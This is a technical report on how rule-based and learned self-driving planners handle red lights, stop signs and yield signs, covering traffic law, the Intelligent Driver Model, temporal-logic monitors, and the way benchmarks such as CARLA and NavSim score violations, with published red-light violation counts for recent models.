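# Traffic-rule compliance of learned driving models at yield signs and traffic lights

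## What a traffic light and a yield sign require, and what a learned driving model is

A learned driving model is a computer program that has learned, from recorded driving or from trial and error, to drive a car or plan its path. If it stops at a red light, that is because stopping was part of the driving it copied or part of what earned it a reward, not because someone programmed the rule. Traffic rules are therefore awkward for such models, mostly at junctions, where a driver's right to go depends on a light, a sign or another car.

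A driver coming up a side street to a busier road stops at a red light and waits at the white line, even if the main road is empty in both directions. If a yield sign (a "give way" sign in British usage) replaces the light, the right action depends on the traffic. A driver who finds the main road empty slows down, looks left and right and drives on without stopping, but a driver who sees a van approaching has to wait at the line.

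### What each control requires

The United Nations' *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, is the closest thing to a common text for these rules. Riigi Teataja, Estonia's state gazette, publishes a consolidated version with later amendments. Article 23 prohibits vehicles from passing the stop line on red, with no exception for an empty road. If there is no line, they may not pass the level of the signal. If the signal is in the middle or on the far side of the junction, they may not enter the junction or move on to its pedestrian crossing.

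A driver must stop for an amber light unless the car is already too close to stop safely, which depends almost entirely on the driver's own speed and distance from the line. At 50 km/h, with a one-second reaction time and ordinary braking (3 metres per second squared), a car needs about 46 metres to stop, so a driver 60 metres from the line should stop and a driver 20 metres from it should carry on. Even on green, a driver may not enter a junction so congested that the car would probably still be in it when the lights change. A driver who follows an additional green arrow must let the traffic in the stream ahead pass first.

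At a stop sign, the driver must halt before entering the junction, even when there is no other traffic, and then give way to vehicles on the road ahead. Under the convention, authorities should put up a stop sign only where they see a reason to make drivers stop, especially poor visibility.

The yield sign imposes only the second duty. Article 1 of the convention defines "giving way" as not continuing or resuming a manoeuvre if doing so "might compel the drivers of other vehicles" to change speed or direction abruptly. The companion treaty on drivers' conduct, the *Convention on Road Traffic*, uses the same definition. The driver therefore has to predict how the van would react if the car pulled out, and decide whether that reaction would be abrupt.

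The rule at a yield sign leaves room for judgement. Suppose a car starts from rest, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and has to cover 12 metres to clear the main road, which takes about 3.5 seconds. If a van travelling at 50 km/h is 150 metres away, it needs almost 11 seconds to arrive, and the car's driver may go. If the van is 30 metres away, it arrives in about 2 seconds, and the car's driver must wait. If it is 60 metres away, it arrives less than a second after the car has cleared the road, and two careful people could disagree about whether the van's driver would have braked abruptly.

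American practice follows the Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), although state traffic codes set drivers' binding duties. The manual's chapter *Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (FHWA, 2023) assigns the STOP sign to approaches where drivers must always come to a full stop. At a YIELD sign, drivers need to slow to a reasonable speed, or stop when necessary to avoid interfering with conflicting traffic. Taken literally, this is a little stricter than the Vienna wording, since a driver can interfere with another vehicle without making it brake hard.

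At junctions with no sign or light, drivers have to work out priority from the general rules of the road, such as giving way to traffic from the right. FHWA suggests leaving a junction without signs or lights only in quiet places, for instance where fewer than 1,000 road users enter it a day. Roundabouts in the United States have yield signs at every entrance and none on the circle, so entering cars wait for circulating ones.

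Traffic-light rules differ between countries more in their exceptions than in their core. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right on red after stopping unless a sign forbids it, so FHWA's chapter includes several "No Turn on Red" signs. A notice that the United Nations (2026) circulated describes another country's rule, which allows a right turn on red only where a plate with a green arrow hangs beside the light, and only after the driver stops and checks that the way is clear. A model that had copied American drivers would break that rule by turning right on red where the plate was missing. Austria also lets its green lights flash, according to the United Nations record of reservations to the convention.

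Traffic signs overlap heavily between countries. For *TrafficSignBench*, a simulation test of whether driving software obeys signs, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) looked for equivalents of 34 signs from the Russian traffic code in six other countries. They found equivalents for 84% of the signs in France, 91% in both Germany and China, and 100% in Turkey.

Both rulebooks have changed since the versions described above. FHWA's *11th Edition of the MUTCD with Revision 1* (2025) is now the official US edition. Amendments to the Vienna Convention took effect on 12 November 2026 for every party except Chile and the Netherlands, according to the United Nations' *Acceptation d'amendements à la Convention* (2026). A summary on the OpenStreetMap forum, *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, lists mostly changes to numbering and design, including the replacement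 of an older round stop sign with the red octagon.

### Four steps in obeying a control

Obeying any of these controls takes four steps, and a driver or a program can fail at each one separately.

1. **See the control.** The driver has to notice the light or sign and recognise it. A sign has a fixed shape. A light also has a state, which can change while the car approaches.

2. **Link it to one's lane.** The usual name for this is lane association. A sign normally holds for the whole width of the carriageway, but under Article 6 of the convention authorities may apply it to particular lanes, and the same goes for traffic lights. An arrow-shaped light binds only drivers going in the direction of the arrow. One junction can even have both kinds of control at once: under FHWA's manual, a right-turn lane behind a traffic island may have a yield sign while a traffic light governs the lanes beside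 it.

3. **Judge the situation.** At a steady red light there is almost nothing to judge. At a yield sign this step is nearly the whole task, because the driver has to find the other vehicles, estimate their speed and decide whether the gap is long enough.

4. **Act at the right place.** The car must stop at the stop line, or where the line would be. A car that halts two metres past it has broken the rule, and so has one that rolls slowly over it at a stop sign.

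At a stop sign, the view through the windscreen is the same just before the car has halted and just after, but the driver must stop in the first case and may go in the second. The driver therefore has to remember having stopped. A program that uses only the current camera image, with no record of its own speed or recent past, cannot tell the two moments apart.

### How driving software is built

Most conventional self-driving software is modular, meaning that it splits the work into stages. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, describes the usual stages as perception, prediction of what other road users will do, and planning, with hand-written rules as the most common approach to planning. At the red light on the side street, the perception stage detects a red light and a stop line 40 metres ahead, and the planner applies a rule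 to stop there. If the car runs the light, engineers can check each stage's output to find the one that went wrong. However, errors add up as they pass from stage to stage. Engineers also tune each stage for its own target, so a better light detector does not necessarily improve the driving.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that goes from sensor data to a planned path or to steering and braking. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to ALVINN, a 1988 system in which a simple neural network produced steering commands from camera and laser range finder input. At a red light, a modern end-to-end model receives the camera images and should return a path that ends at the stop line. Training adjusts all of the model's parameters to improve that final output, and no part of the network has to represent the fact that the light is red. Designers can add intermediate outputs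 of this kind, and several of the strongest systems in the survey have them, with separate perception and planning parts trained together.

A planner with structured input receives data on where the cars are, how fast they are moving, where the lanes run and sometimes which signs apply. Some of these planners are learned and some are ordinary code. The Intelligent Driver Model, for example, is a formula that sets a car's speed from the gap to the car in front, and it contains nothing about signs. PlanT-2, which Smirnova and colleagues tested, is a learned planner of this type. In the version they retrained, a yield sign is an entry in a list of objects, with its class already filled in.

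Much of the research described as learned driving tests planners with structured input. These planners take less compute to train and are easier to run in large numbers, and Chen and colleagues note that work on learning from rewards relies heavily on such compact descriptions of the scene. But a planner of this kind doesn't have to detect the sign, because its input already contains the result of the first of the four steps, and often the second. Its results can show whether a learned model can judge a gap at a yield sign, but not whether a model with cameras would have spotted the sign behind a parked truck.

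### How models learn, and how researchers test them

The most common way to train a driving model is imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce the actions of an expert, either a person or another program. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, researchers collect pairs (s, a), where s is a situation and a is the expert's action in it. They then adjust the model π to minimise the average of a loss ℓ(π(s), a), which measures how far the model's action is from the expert's. For the red light, s might be a set of camera images and a might be the path that a human driver took, slowing down and stopping at the line. The loss does not include the rule itself, so the model learns to stop at red only to the extent that doing so reduces the average loss.

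Reinforcement learning trains a model without an expert. The model tries different actions and receives rewards and penalties, such as a reward for each stretch of route completed and a penalty for hitting something. Almost all of this work takes place in simulators because the model has to be free to make dangerous mistakes. Chen and colleagues report that current work typically rewards simple things such as progress and collision avoidance, and warn that this may encourage risky driving. For example, a model rewarded this way saves time and receives no penalty when it crosses an empty junction on red.

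Researchers sometimes combine reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Roach, one of the systems in the survey, first trains a driver by reinforcement learning on a map-like view available only in the simulator. That driver then collects recordings, and a second model learns from them by imitation.

One of the two main ways to test a driving model is the open-loop test. Researchers show the model a recorded scene, ask for a path and measure its distance from the path the recorded driver took, without ever letting the model drive. Suppose the recorded driver stopped half a metre short of the line at a red light. A model whose path ends one metre further on has run the light, but it scores better than a model that stops five metres before the driver did and breaks no rule. Smirnova and colleagues conclude that open-loop tests make rule violations unobservable by design.

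In a closed-loop test, the model drives, nearly always in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. If it brakes late, it crosses the line. CARLA, an open-source simulator that researchers widely use for such tests, detects violations automatically. NavSim is a benchmark that falls between the two forms. It rolls the planned path forward through a scene in which the other cars do not react. That may be good enough for a red light, but it is a poor fit for a yield sign, where compliance depends on whether another driver would have had to brake.

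Compliance with a yield sign is hard to test even in a closed loop, because the sign only requires a car to give way when other traffic is coming. If traffic is placed at random, the main road may be empty when the tested car arrives, and a planner that ignores yield signs would pass. Smirnova and colleagues avoid this by holding a convoy on the main road and releasing it just as the tested car approaches the junction. Their simulator supplies the signs as data, which rules out detection and recognition errors. A planner that drives into the convoy's path therefore either never learned to use the sign, judged the gap badly, or stopped in the wrong place.

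## How a modular system obeys a light or a yield sign

In a modular system, a programmer writes the rule for stopping at a red light. Most of the engineering goes into giving that rule the right inputs, such as the correct lamp, its colour, the lane and the distance to the stop line. The example here is a car travelling at 50 km/h, 100 metres from a red light. No single public document covers the whole chain from its camera to its brakes, so the example combines three sources. The lamp recognition comes from Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, which documents an early version (2.0) of Baidu's open-source driving platform. The stopping rule comes from Autoware's *Traffic Light*, a manual page for another open-source platform, and the braking comes from a formula that traffic researchers use in simulations.

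### From the lamp to the stop line

Apollo's software starts with a detailed map that stores every traffic light as an identity number and four corner points in three dimensions. It uses the car's position to calculate where those corners should appear in the camera image. The car has a telephoto camera for distant lights and a wide-angle one for lights that are close or off to the side, and the software uses the one with the longest lens that has all the lights in view. Small errors in the map, the car's position or the camera's calibration can put the predicted spot well away from the real light, so a neural network searches a larger region around the predicted spot and draws a box around each light it detects.

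A second network gives each box four probabilities, for black, red, yellow and green. The software accepts the most probable colour only if its probability is high enough, and otherwise records black, which here means "not certain". A last step corrects the colour using earlier frames. It keeps a clear red or green, and replaces an uncertain reading with the last clear one if that had been stable for a while. If sun glare makes one frame uncertain in a run of reds, for example, the output stays red. The software also changes any yellow that follows red back to red, since yellow should come only after green.

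A modular system also uses trained networks to identify the colour of a traffic light, but hand-written code determines how the car responds. Newer recognisers keep this division. *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving* (2025), for example, describes the task as detecting the lights and then classifying their state.

A modular system looks up in its map which light controls its lane. In Autoware's map format, each stretch of lane that a light controls refers to a rule entry, which refers to the light, its bulbs and its stop line. A right-turn lane with its own arrow has its own entry. A person matched the lights to the lanes when drawing the map, so the software never has to infer the match from the image.

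Autoware takes the most reliable recognition result for the light and, if it is neither green nor a matching arrow, creates a stop point at the stop line. It ignores a stop signal that has lasted less than a set time, so that a flickering result does not make the car brake and release repeatedly.

To stop, a modular system can reuse the code that keeps it from hitting the car in front. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) models a light at which a driver has to stop as a stationary "virtual" vehicle. The car-following formula then brings the car to rest at the light, and the program deletes the virtual vehicle when the light turns green.

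### The Intelligent Driver Model

That formula is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* to reproduce motorway jams. In its usual form it has two lines:

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

- v is the car's speed, and dv/dt is its acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes.
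- v₀ is the speed the driver wants, here 50 km/h.
- s is the gap to the vehicle in front, and Δv is how fast the car is closing that gap. At a red light s is the distance to the stop line, and Δv equals v because the virtual car is standing still.
- s\* is the gap the driver would like to have at that moment.
- s₀ is the smallest gap at a standstill (2 m), T the preferred time gap (1.5 s), a the maximum acceleration (1.4 m/s²) and b a comfortable braking rate (2 m/s²). The exponent δ, usually 4, sets how the acceleration fades as the car nears v₀.

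*Agents for Traffic Simulation* gives the values in brackets for a "normal" driver. At 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) the car is already at its desired speed, so the first two terms in the bracket cancel. The desired gap s\* is 2 + 20.8 + 57.6, or about 80 metres. With 100 metres to the line, the formula gives −1.4 × (80/100)², so the car brakes gently at 0.9 m/s². If the red light had appeared when the car was only 50 metres away, it would have braked at 3.6 m/s².

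Treiber and colleagues explain why the braking ends up comfortable in both cases. Let b_k = v²/(2s) be the steady braking that would just stop the car in the distance left. When a car closes quickly on a standing obstacle, the model brakes at roughly b_k²/b. With b at 2 m/s², a car that needs only 1 m/s² brakes at 0.5, so its need rises as it gets closer. A car that needs 3 m/s² brakes at 4.5, so its need falls. Both drift towards 2 m/s². (This leaves out the s₀ + vT part of the desired gap, which in town makes the braking start earlier.)

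The car stops with s equal to s₀, 2 metres short of the virtual vehicle. A programmer who wants the car to stop closer to the line has to place the virtual vehicle beyond the line.

Real self-driving cars brake in a similar way. Li, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction dataset of autonomous vehicles with traffic lights and signs*, fitted the model to 15 red-light stops by cars from Waymo, the American robotaxi company. On four other stops not used in the fitting, its root-mean-square error in acceleration was about 0.33 m/s². Nineteen stops is a small sample of the dataset's 13,397, and a good fit does not mean that Waymo's software contains the formula. At the fitted maximum acceleration of 0.25 m/s², a car would take more than half a minute to go from rest to 30 km/h, so the fit describes only stopping.

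Some planners use this model, including a simple baseline in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded real-world driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) describes how the baseline searches the map for lane centrelines to follow and uses the model to set the speed along them.

### The yellow light

At a yellow light, the program has to decide whether to create the virtual vehicle. From 50 km/h, the car again needs about 46 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction and braking at 3 m/s². If the yellow lasts three seconds, the car covers about 42 metres before red. It can stop if it is more than 46 metres from the line and cross in time if it is less than 42 metres away, but between those distances it can do neither at that braking rate. At 44 metres, it must either cross about 0.2 seconds after the light turns red or brake at 3.2 m/s².

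Engineers call this stretch the dilemma zone. With a three-second yellow, it is only four metres long at 50 km/h. At 60 km/h it is 13 metres long, because the car needs 63 metres to stop but covers only 50 in three seconds. At 50 km/h, a yellow of 3.3 seconds would remove the zone, and with a four-second yellow a car 46 to 56 metres from the line could either stop or reach it before the light turns red.

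To obey the light in the dilemma zone, Autoware makes an emergency stop, braking harder than its normal limits allow. Where the car could either stop or pass, it stops. Below a set speed, it always stops for yellow. These rules work only if the yellow time set in the software matches the real light. If the software is set to four seconds and the yellow lasts three, the car can continue when it should stop and cross on red.

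*Agents for Traffic Simulation* uses a simpler test, which compares the braking the formula requires with a limit for safe braking. For a car at 50 km/h and 50 metres from the light, the formula requires 3.6 m/s², so the car stops if the limit is 4 m/s² but drives on if it is 2 m/s². The test does not account for the length of the yellow. The car that drives on takes 3.6 seconds to reach the line, so a limit chosen for comfort makes it run the red light if the yellow lasts three seconds.

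### The yield sign as a gap test

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) does not help at a yield sign. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on nuPlan, explains that IDM works with one controlled car and one lead object and does not account for other lanes, which makes merging tricky. A van on the main road is not in front of the car, so the formula would let the car pull out without yielding. Plain IDM scored 14.6% on the priority signs in TrafficSignBench, and 81.2% after Smirnova and colleagues added explicit sign rules.

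To yield, a modular system also needs a gap test. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), from the University of Michigan's Mcity centre, defines a "conflict zone" where the two paths cross. The yielding car should clear the zone before the next oncoming vehicle arrives, with a safety margin in seconds. Suppose the car needs 6 seconds to clear it. A van 60 metres away at 13.9 m/s arrives in 4.3 seconds, so the car waits. A van 100 metres away at the same speed arrives in 7.2 seconds, so the car may go with 1.2 seconds to spare.

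That margin shrinks if the software has underestimated the van's speed. At 60 km/h, the van would arrive in exactly 6 seconds. Engineers therefore add time before and after the predicted arrival. *Intersection*, the manual page for Autoware's junction code, describes how the software predicts when the other vehicle will reach the car's path and widens that moment into an interval. If the car would still be in the way during the interval, the software inserts a stop line. With a margin of two seconds, the van 100 metres away blocks the junction from 5.2 seconds onwards, so the car has to wait. One unsafe result is enough to stop the car, but it starts moving only after the result has been "safe" for a set time.

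Once the car can no longer stop before the other lane, Autoware stops checking for collisions, because braking in the middle of the junction could be worse than clearing it. Safety then depends on the decision made before that point. The manual describes a perfectly safe decision in advance as almost impossible with limited detection range, and lists a better response as future work.

The yield sign itself hardly appears in the sources. Autoware requires map-makers to attach a right-of-way tag to the lanes that need one, and the junction code reads the tag. In *Navigating roundabouts and unprotected turns in autonomous driving*, Gulzar worked on give-way areas with Autoware and reports an 87% success rate in navigating them on real data.

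### A junction rule in temporal logic

The rules so far are scattered through the code as thresholds and special cases, which makes it hard to check whether they add up to the law. One alternative is to write the rule itself as a formula. Temporal logic is ordinary logic ("and", "not", "if … then") with extra symbols for time. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did this for German junction rules, using the traffic regulations, court decisions, legal commentaries and advice from lawyers. Their stop-sign rule reads:

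G( (passing_stop_line ∧ at_traffic_sign(stop) ∧ ¬relevant_traffic_light) ⇒ O( G[0, t] (stop_line_in_front ∧ in_standstill) ) )

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G( … ) | at every moment of the drive |
| passing_stop_line | the line is in front of the car now and no longer in front at the next time step |
| ∧ | and |
| at_traffic_sign(stop) | a stop sign applies to the car's lane |
| ¬relevant_traffic_light | no working traffic light controls the junction |
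| ⇒ | if the left side is true, the right side must be true |
| O( … ) | at least once before now |
| G[0, t] | without a break for t seconds, here 3 |
| stop_line_in_front | the line is ahead and less than 1 metre away |
| in_standstill | the speed is within 0.1 m/s of zero |

In plain words, a car that crosses the line at a stop sign with no working light must, at some earlier time, have stood still within a metre of the line for three seconds. The symbol O means "at some earlier time", and the rule needs it because a single camera image does not show whether the car has already stopped.

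A monitor is a program that runs through a recorded or simulated drive and checks at each time step whether each of these statements is true. If a car stands still for two seconds and then crosses, the monitor reports a violation at the moment of crossing. It would also report a violation for the IDM car described earlier, which stops 2 metres back and so never comes within one metre, although most people would say that car obeyed the sign. The formula is exact, but someone had to choose its thresholds of three seconds and one metre.

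Linear temporal logic, an older language, can put events in order but cannot state a duration. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) draws on a version of the UK Highway Code's junction rules written in this logic. That version represents "a safe gap" only by the abbreviation SG, so the number of seconds that makes a gap safe has to be specified elsewhere.

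Maierhofer and colleagues set numerical thresholds for obeying a yield sign. They assign a priority number of 2 to a yield sign, 1 to a stop sign and 5 to traffic going straight ahead on a priority road. A car may not enter the junction if it would endanger a vehicle with a higher number. Endangering means, among other things, that the other vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres behind the car, or reaches the shared area less than a second after the car was in it. The braking threshold replaces the Vienna Convention's "abruptly" and is fairly strict, since 1 m/s² is mild braking.

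They then used a monitor called Hydra to check human drivers at two German junctions filmed by a drone. Almost all gave way correctly, but only about 90% followed the stop-line rule, even though most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign. Drivers who broke it rolled through slowly or stopped on the line or just past it. In simulated traffic with random behaviour, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late.

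### Where the design breaks

Engineers who call a red light "handled by design" mean that the code states the rule. The car can still break it.

The most direct way for a modular system to run a red light is to misread the lamp. If the recogniser reports green for a red light, the planner follows its rule and drives through. Autoware's manual says that its traffic-light rule depends greatly on the accuracy of detection. By default, if the software has never received a signal for a light, it treats that as permission to pass. A truck that hides the lamp for the whole approach could therefore make the car treat a red light as green, leaving only the separate check for crossing traffic to stop it.

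A wrong map causes failures that better cameras cannot fix. Apollo's software looks for lamps only where the map places them, so it would never search for a temporary light at roadworks if the light was missing from the map. If a map-maker links a lane to its neighbour's arrow, the car obeys the wrong lamp even when it detects every lamp correctly. Autoware checks all conflicting lanes if there is no right-of-way tag, so a missing tag delays the car, but a tag on the wrong lane makes the car ignore traffic that it should wait for.

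When a traffic light goes dark, the correct behaviour depends on what else is at the junction. Maierhofer and colleagues treat the light as absent, so the priority signs apply. Autoware stops if it received a signal earlier and that signal has timed out, but passes if it never received one. If the recogniser returns nothing for a dark light, Autoware can therefore stop or pass at the same broken light, depending on whether the light failed after or before the car came into range.

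A modular system can also meet situations that nobody coded. Maierhofer and colleagues leave out police officers' signals, pedestrians, cyclists and blocked views. Autoware's junction code has separate behaviour for a blocked exit, a hidden lane, a car waiting in the way and several other situations, but it does not formally support roundabouts, where yield signs are standard. Even with long experience on the road, developers can still miss cases, and Waymo has recalled its software more than once.

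The last failure is waiting too long, which breaks no rule but becomes more likely with every safety margin. If vehicles on the main road arrive at random at a rate of q per second, the average wait for a gap of g seconds is (e^(qg) − 1 − qg)/q. With 1,200 vehicles an hour, a car that needs a 6-second gap waits about 13 seconds on average. Adding a two-second margin raises that to 32 seconds, and some drivers behind the car will start to overtake or honk. In Autoware, if another driver stops to let the car through, the code counts the stopped vehicle as an obstruction and holds the car at the line, so both wait.

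## How often learned models run red lights and stop signs in simulation

A learned model has no written rule to inspect, so the practical way to measure how often it runs red lights is to have it approach many of them and count the violations. Most published counts for end-to-end models come from the CARLA simulator and depend on what its checkers treat as a violation.

### What CARLA counts

CARLA's official test suite, the Leaderboard, sends a car along a fixed route and runs a set of checkers during the drive. The checkers get the true positions of the car and stop lines and the state of every light from the simulator, so they always have the correct light color. The red-light checker records a violation when the rear of the car crosses its lane's stop line while the light is red. It does not penalize crossing on yellow or stopping with the front half of the car over the line, although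 stopping there breaks the Vienna Convention's rule.

CARLA's stop-sign checker passes a car if its speed drops almost to zero at any point in a zone in front of the line. The stop can be momentary, whereas the German rule in temporal logic requires three seconds. The checker also doesn't assess what the car does next, so a car that stops and then pulls out in front of a van still counts as having obeyed the sign.

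No checker covers yield signs. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) break infractions down into collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, driving outside the lane, leaving the route, getting stuck, red lights and stop signs. Version 2.0 of the Leaderboard also penalises a car for holding up an emergency vehicle. But a car that ignores a yield sign and makes another vehicle brake hard is not penalised unless the two collide.

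The main result of a CARLA test is the driving score. For each route, it is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction:

driving score = route completion (%) × p₁ × p₂ × …

In versions 1.0 and 2.0 of the Leaderboard, the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign.

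If a route has a red light halfway along, a model that runs the light and reaches the end gets a driving score of 100 × 0.7 = 70. If it also hits a car in the junction, it scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 42. A model that stops at the light but never sets off again scores 50, because it has completed half the route. Running the light without a collision therefore scores higher than stopping and never restarting, and this holds for any light in the first 70% of the route.

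Multiplying route completion by a penalty for each infraction can reward a model for stopping early on long routes. If a route has ten evenly spaced red lights and a model runs all of them, it finishes with 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 points. If it had parked just after the third light, it would have scored 30 × 0.7³, or 10.3. Nguyen and colleagues point out this incentive, and for routes of about 12 km they add a second score that corrects for distance.

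Bench2Drive, a CARLA test of 220 short routes that each present one traffic situation, adds a stricter measure called the success rate. This is the share of routes that a model finishes without any infraction other than driving too slowly. Running one red light fails the route, but so does a minor collision with another car. Neither the driving score nor the success rate shows how many failures involved running a red light.

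### Tests that barely register a red light

An open-loop test reports an average path error in metres, which a rare violation barely changes. Suppose a model's error is 0.5 metres in ordinary driving, but in one frame out of a hundred, the recorded driver is braking for a red light and the model plans a path that ends 6 metres too far ahead. Its average error is still only about 0.56 metres. The test also doesn't show the consequences of the mistake, because the next frame shows the recorded car braking properly whatever the model planned.

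In published results, this error is only loosely related to overall driving performance. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the average error and driving score of a range of models on Bench2Drive. UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, had an average error of 0.73 metres and a driving score of 46. TCP-traj, a simpler model, had more than twice the error (1.70 metres) but a higher driving score of 60.

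In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) also found that driving success can change greatly with little change in path error, this time within a single model, the six-camera BevAD. When they shrank the internal overhead view that its planner uses from 100 × 100 cells to 25 × 15, the success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 36% to 57%, while the path error fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres.

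NavSim, which rolls a planned path forward for four seconds through a recorded scene, does check traffic lights. Its second version includes a traffic-light compliance score, for which a planner must keep its path from running a red light. The test has two stages, one that starts from real recorded scenes and one that starts from synthetic views near the path the planner chose. These are four of the planners that Zhang and colleagues tested:

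| Planner | Total score | Light compliance, real scenes | Light compliance, synthetic scenes | Staying on the road, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 25.1 | 99.5% | 98.0% | 70.2% |
| DiffusionDrive | 29.4 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 72.4% |
| DrivoR | 48.3 | 100% | 98.6% | 88.4% |
| DrivoR with extra simulated data and training on lights and signs | 57.9 | 100% | 99.3% | 91.8% |

The total more than doubles from the first row to the last, while compliance with traffic lights stays between about 97% and 100% for all the planners compared.

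The set-up makes such high figures unsurprising. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in four seconds, so if it starts 100 metres from a red light, any reasonable plan complies. A car already waiting at the light complies by staying still. A plan can fail only if the car is moving close to a red light or sets off too early after waiting at one. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comfortably Stuck* that NavSim also queries the model only once, so the model cannot revise its plan.

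The share of scenes that test whether the planner obeys a light is missing. If only one scene in ten did, a compliance of 98% would mean that the planner ran the light in one in five of those scenes. Small differences in compliance may therefore matter. When Zhang and colleagues trained LTF to recognise lights and signs, its compliance in the synthetic scenes rose from 98.0% to 98.9%, so its violations fell by nearly half.

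### Early tests left lights out of the score

The first CARLA benchmark, from 2017, counted an episode as a success if the car reached its goal, whatever happened on the way. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with a harder test, NoCrash, in which a serious collision ends the episode as a failure. The test has 25 episodes at each of three traffic levels (none, moderate and dense) and includes a town and weather absent from the training data.

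Running a red light did not end a NoCrash episode unless a crash followed, so in the town without traffic, a model could have run every red light and still achieved a perfect success rate. Codevilla and colleagues measured the percentage of traffic-light violations and reported it in the supplementary material. Their models learned from a program that always obeyed traffic rules, so they could not have copied any violations from it.

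The Leaderboard deducted points for running red lights, but papers kept reporting total scores. Bench2Drive groups its routes by the skill they require, and results on its "Traffic Sign" group give a rough series over time. *TrajWAM* (Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues, 2026) reports that TCP (2022) succeeded on 7% of the routes in this group, VAD (2023) on 19%, DriveTransformer (2025) on 52% and SimLingo (2025) on 78%. TrajWAM, a vision-language model adapted to output a driving path, reached 77%.

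That is a large improvement, although the last two figures suggest it has slowed. It measures compliance with lights less directly than the group's name implies, because a model that stops correctly at the light and then hits a turning car also fails the route. Some papers merge the categories, as Holtz and colleagues do with a "dynamic infraction rate" that adds up collisions with other road users, red-light violations and stop-sign violations. Their four test versions of BevAD had between 0.39 and 0.51 such infractions per route, but the sum does not show which kind a model committed.

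### Counts for recent models

Nguyen and colleagues' TransFuser v6 has one of the highest published scores on Bench2Drive. It drives with cameras, lidar and radar, and learned by imitating a rule-based program that gets its information directly from the simulator. Its best version has a driving score of 95 and a success rate of 87%.

A model with a driving score of 95 and a success rate of 87% over 220 routes could have run red lights on anywhere from 0 to 29 routes, a range too wide to be of much use. The driving score means that the model lost 5 points per route on average, or 1,100 points in total. A model loses 30 points for running a red light on a completed route, so about 36 such violations would account for the whole loss. The success rate gives a tighter limit, because 87% leaves only 29 failed routes.

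Nguyen and colleagues report red-light and stop-sign infractions per 100 km separately, but only as bars in a chart and only for intermediate versions of the model. They report that infractions in general fell with each improvement to the training data and the design, except for leaving the route, which became more frequent.

Fang and colleagues published a fuller audit. They sorted every one of TrajWAM's 220 Bench2Drive routes by outcome:

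| Outcome | Routes |
|---|---|
| Finished without a disqualifying infraction | 166 |
| Finished, but left the route on the way | 9 |
| Finished, but hit a vehicle | 8 |
| Finished, but drove outside the lane | 5 |
| Finished, but ran a red light | 1 |
| Finished, but hit a fixed object | 1 |
| Did not finish: left the route | 12 |
| Did not finish: ran out of time | 12 |
| Did not finish: got stuck | 5 |
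| Did not finish: the driving program crashed | 1 |

Running one red light in 190 finished routes is a good result. The audit doesn't show how many red lights were run on the 30 unfinished routes, because it lists only why each one ended. A car that ran a light and then left the route appears as a route deviation. Infractions did occur on those routes, since 13 of all 54 failures involved a collision with a vehicle, compared with eight among the finished routes.

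BevAD's success rate is close to TrajWAM's, at 73% against 75%, but its rate of red-light violations is different. Holtz and colleagues found these violations in 19% of BevAD's unsuccessful runs. Since 27% of runs were unsuccessful, that is about 5% of all runs, or 11 of 220 routes. In one example, the car waited for pedestrians to cross and then drove through a red light. Two models with similar success rates may therefore differ several-fold in how often they run red lights.

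The other recent counts come from harder routes. For *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) built 100 CARLA routes around common hazards: 75 with a work zone, 10 with a pedestrian stepping into the road, and 15 with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user hidden from view. They tested SimLingo, which uses a single front camera, and a smaller version of TransFuser v6 (which they call LEAD), without retraining either. The driving score of TransFuser v6 fell from 95 on Bench2Drive to 40, and SimLingo's from 85 to 41. Each model collided on more than 40% of the routes.

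TransFuser v6 ran a red light on 3 of the 100 routes and SimLingo on 6. Seven of these nine violations happened on a clear day. Sahu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are weak at deciding when a visible light requires them to stop, since bad visibility cannot explain these seven.

### What such small counts can support

All of these counts are small enough for chance to matter, so the table below adds a 95% Wilson interval to each. Fang and colleagues use the same formula for their success rate. The formula treats each route as an independent trial.

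| Model | Test | Routes with a red-light violation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrajWAM (Fang and colleagues) | Bench2Drive, finished routes only | 1 of 190 | 0.1–2.9% |
| BevAD (Holtz and colleagues) | Bench2Drive | about 11 of 220 | roughly 3–9% |
| TransFuser v6 (Sahu and colleagues) | Safe2Drive | 3 of 100 | 1.0–8.5% |
| SimLingo (Sahu and colleagues) | Safe2Drive | 6 of 100 | 2.8–12.5% |

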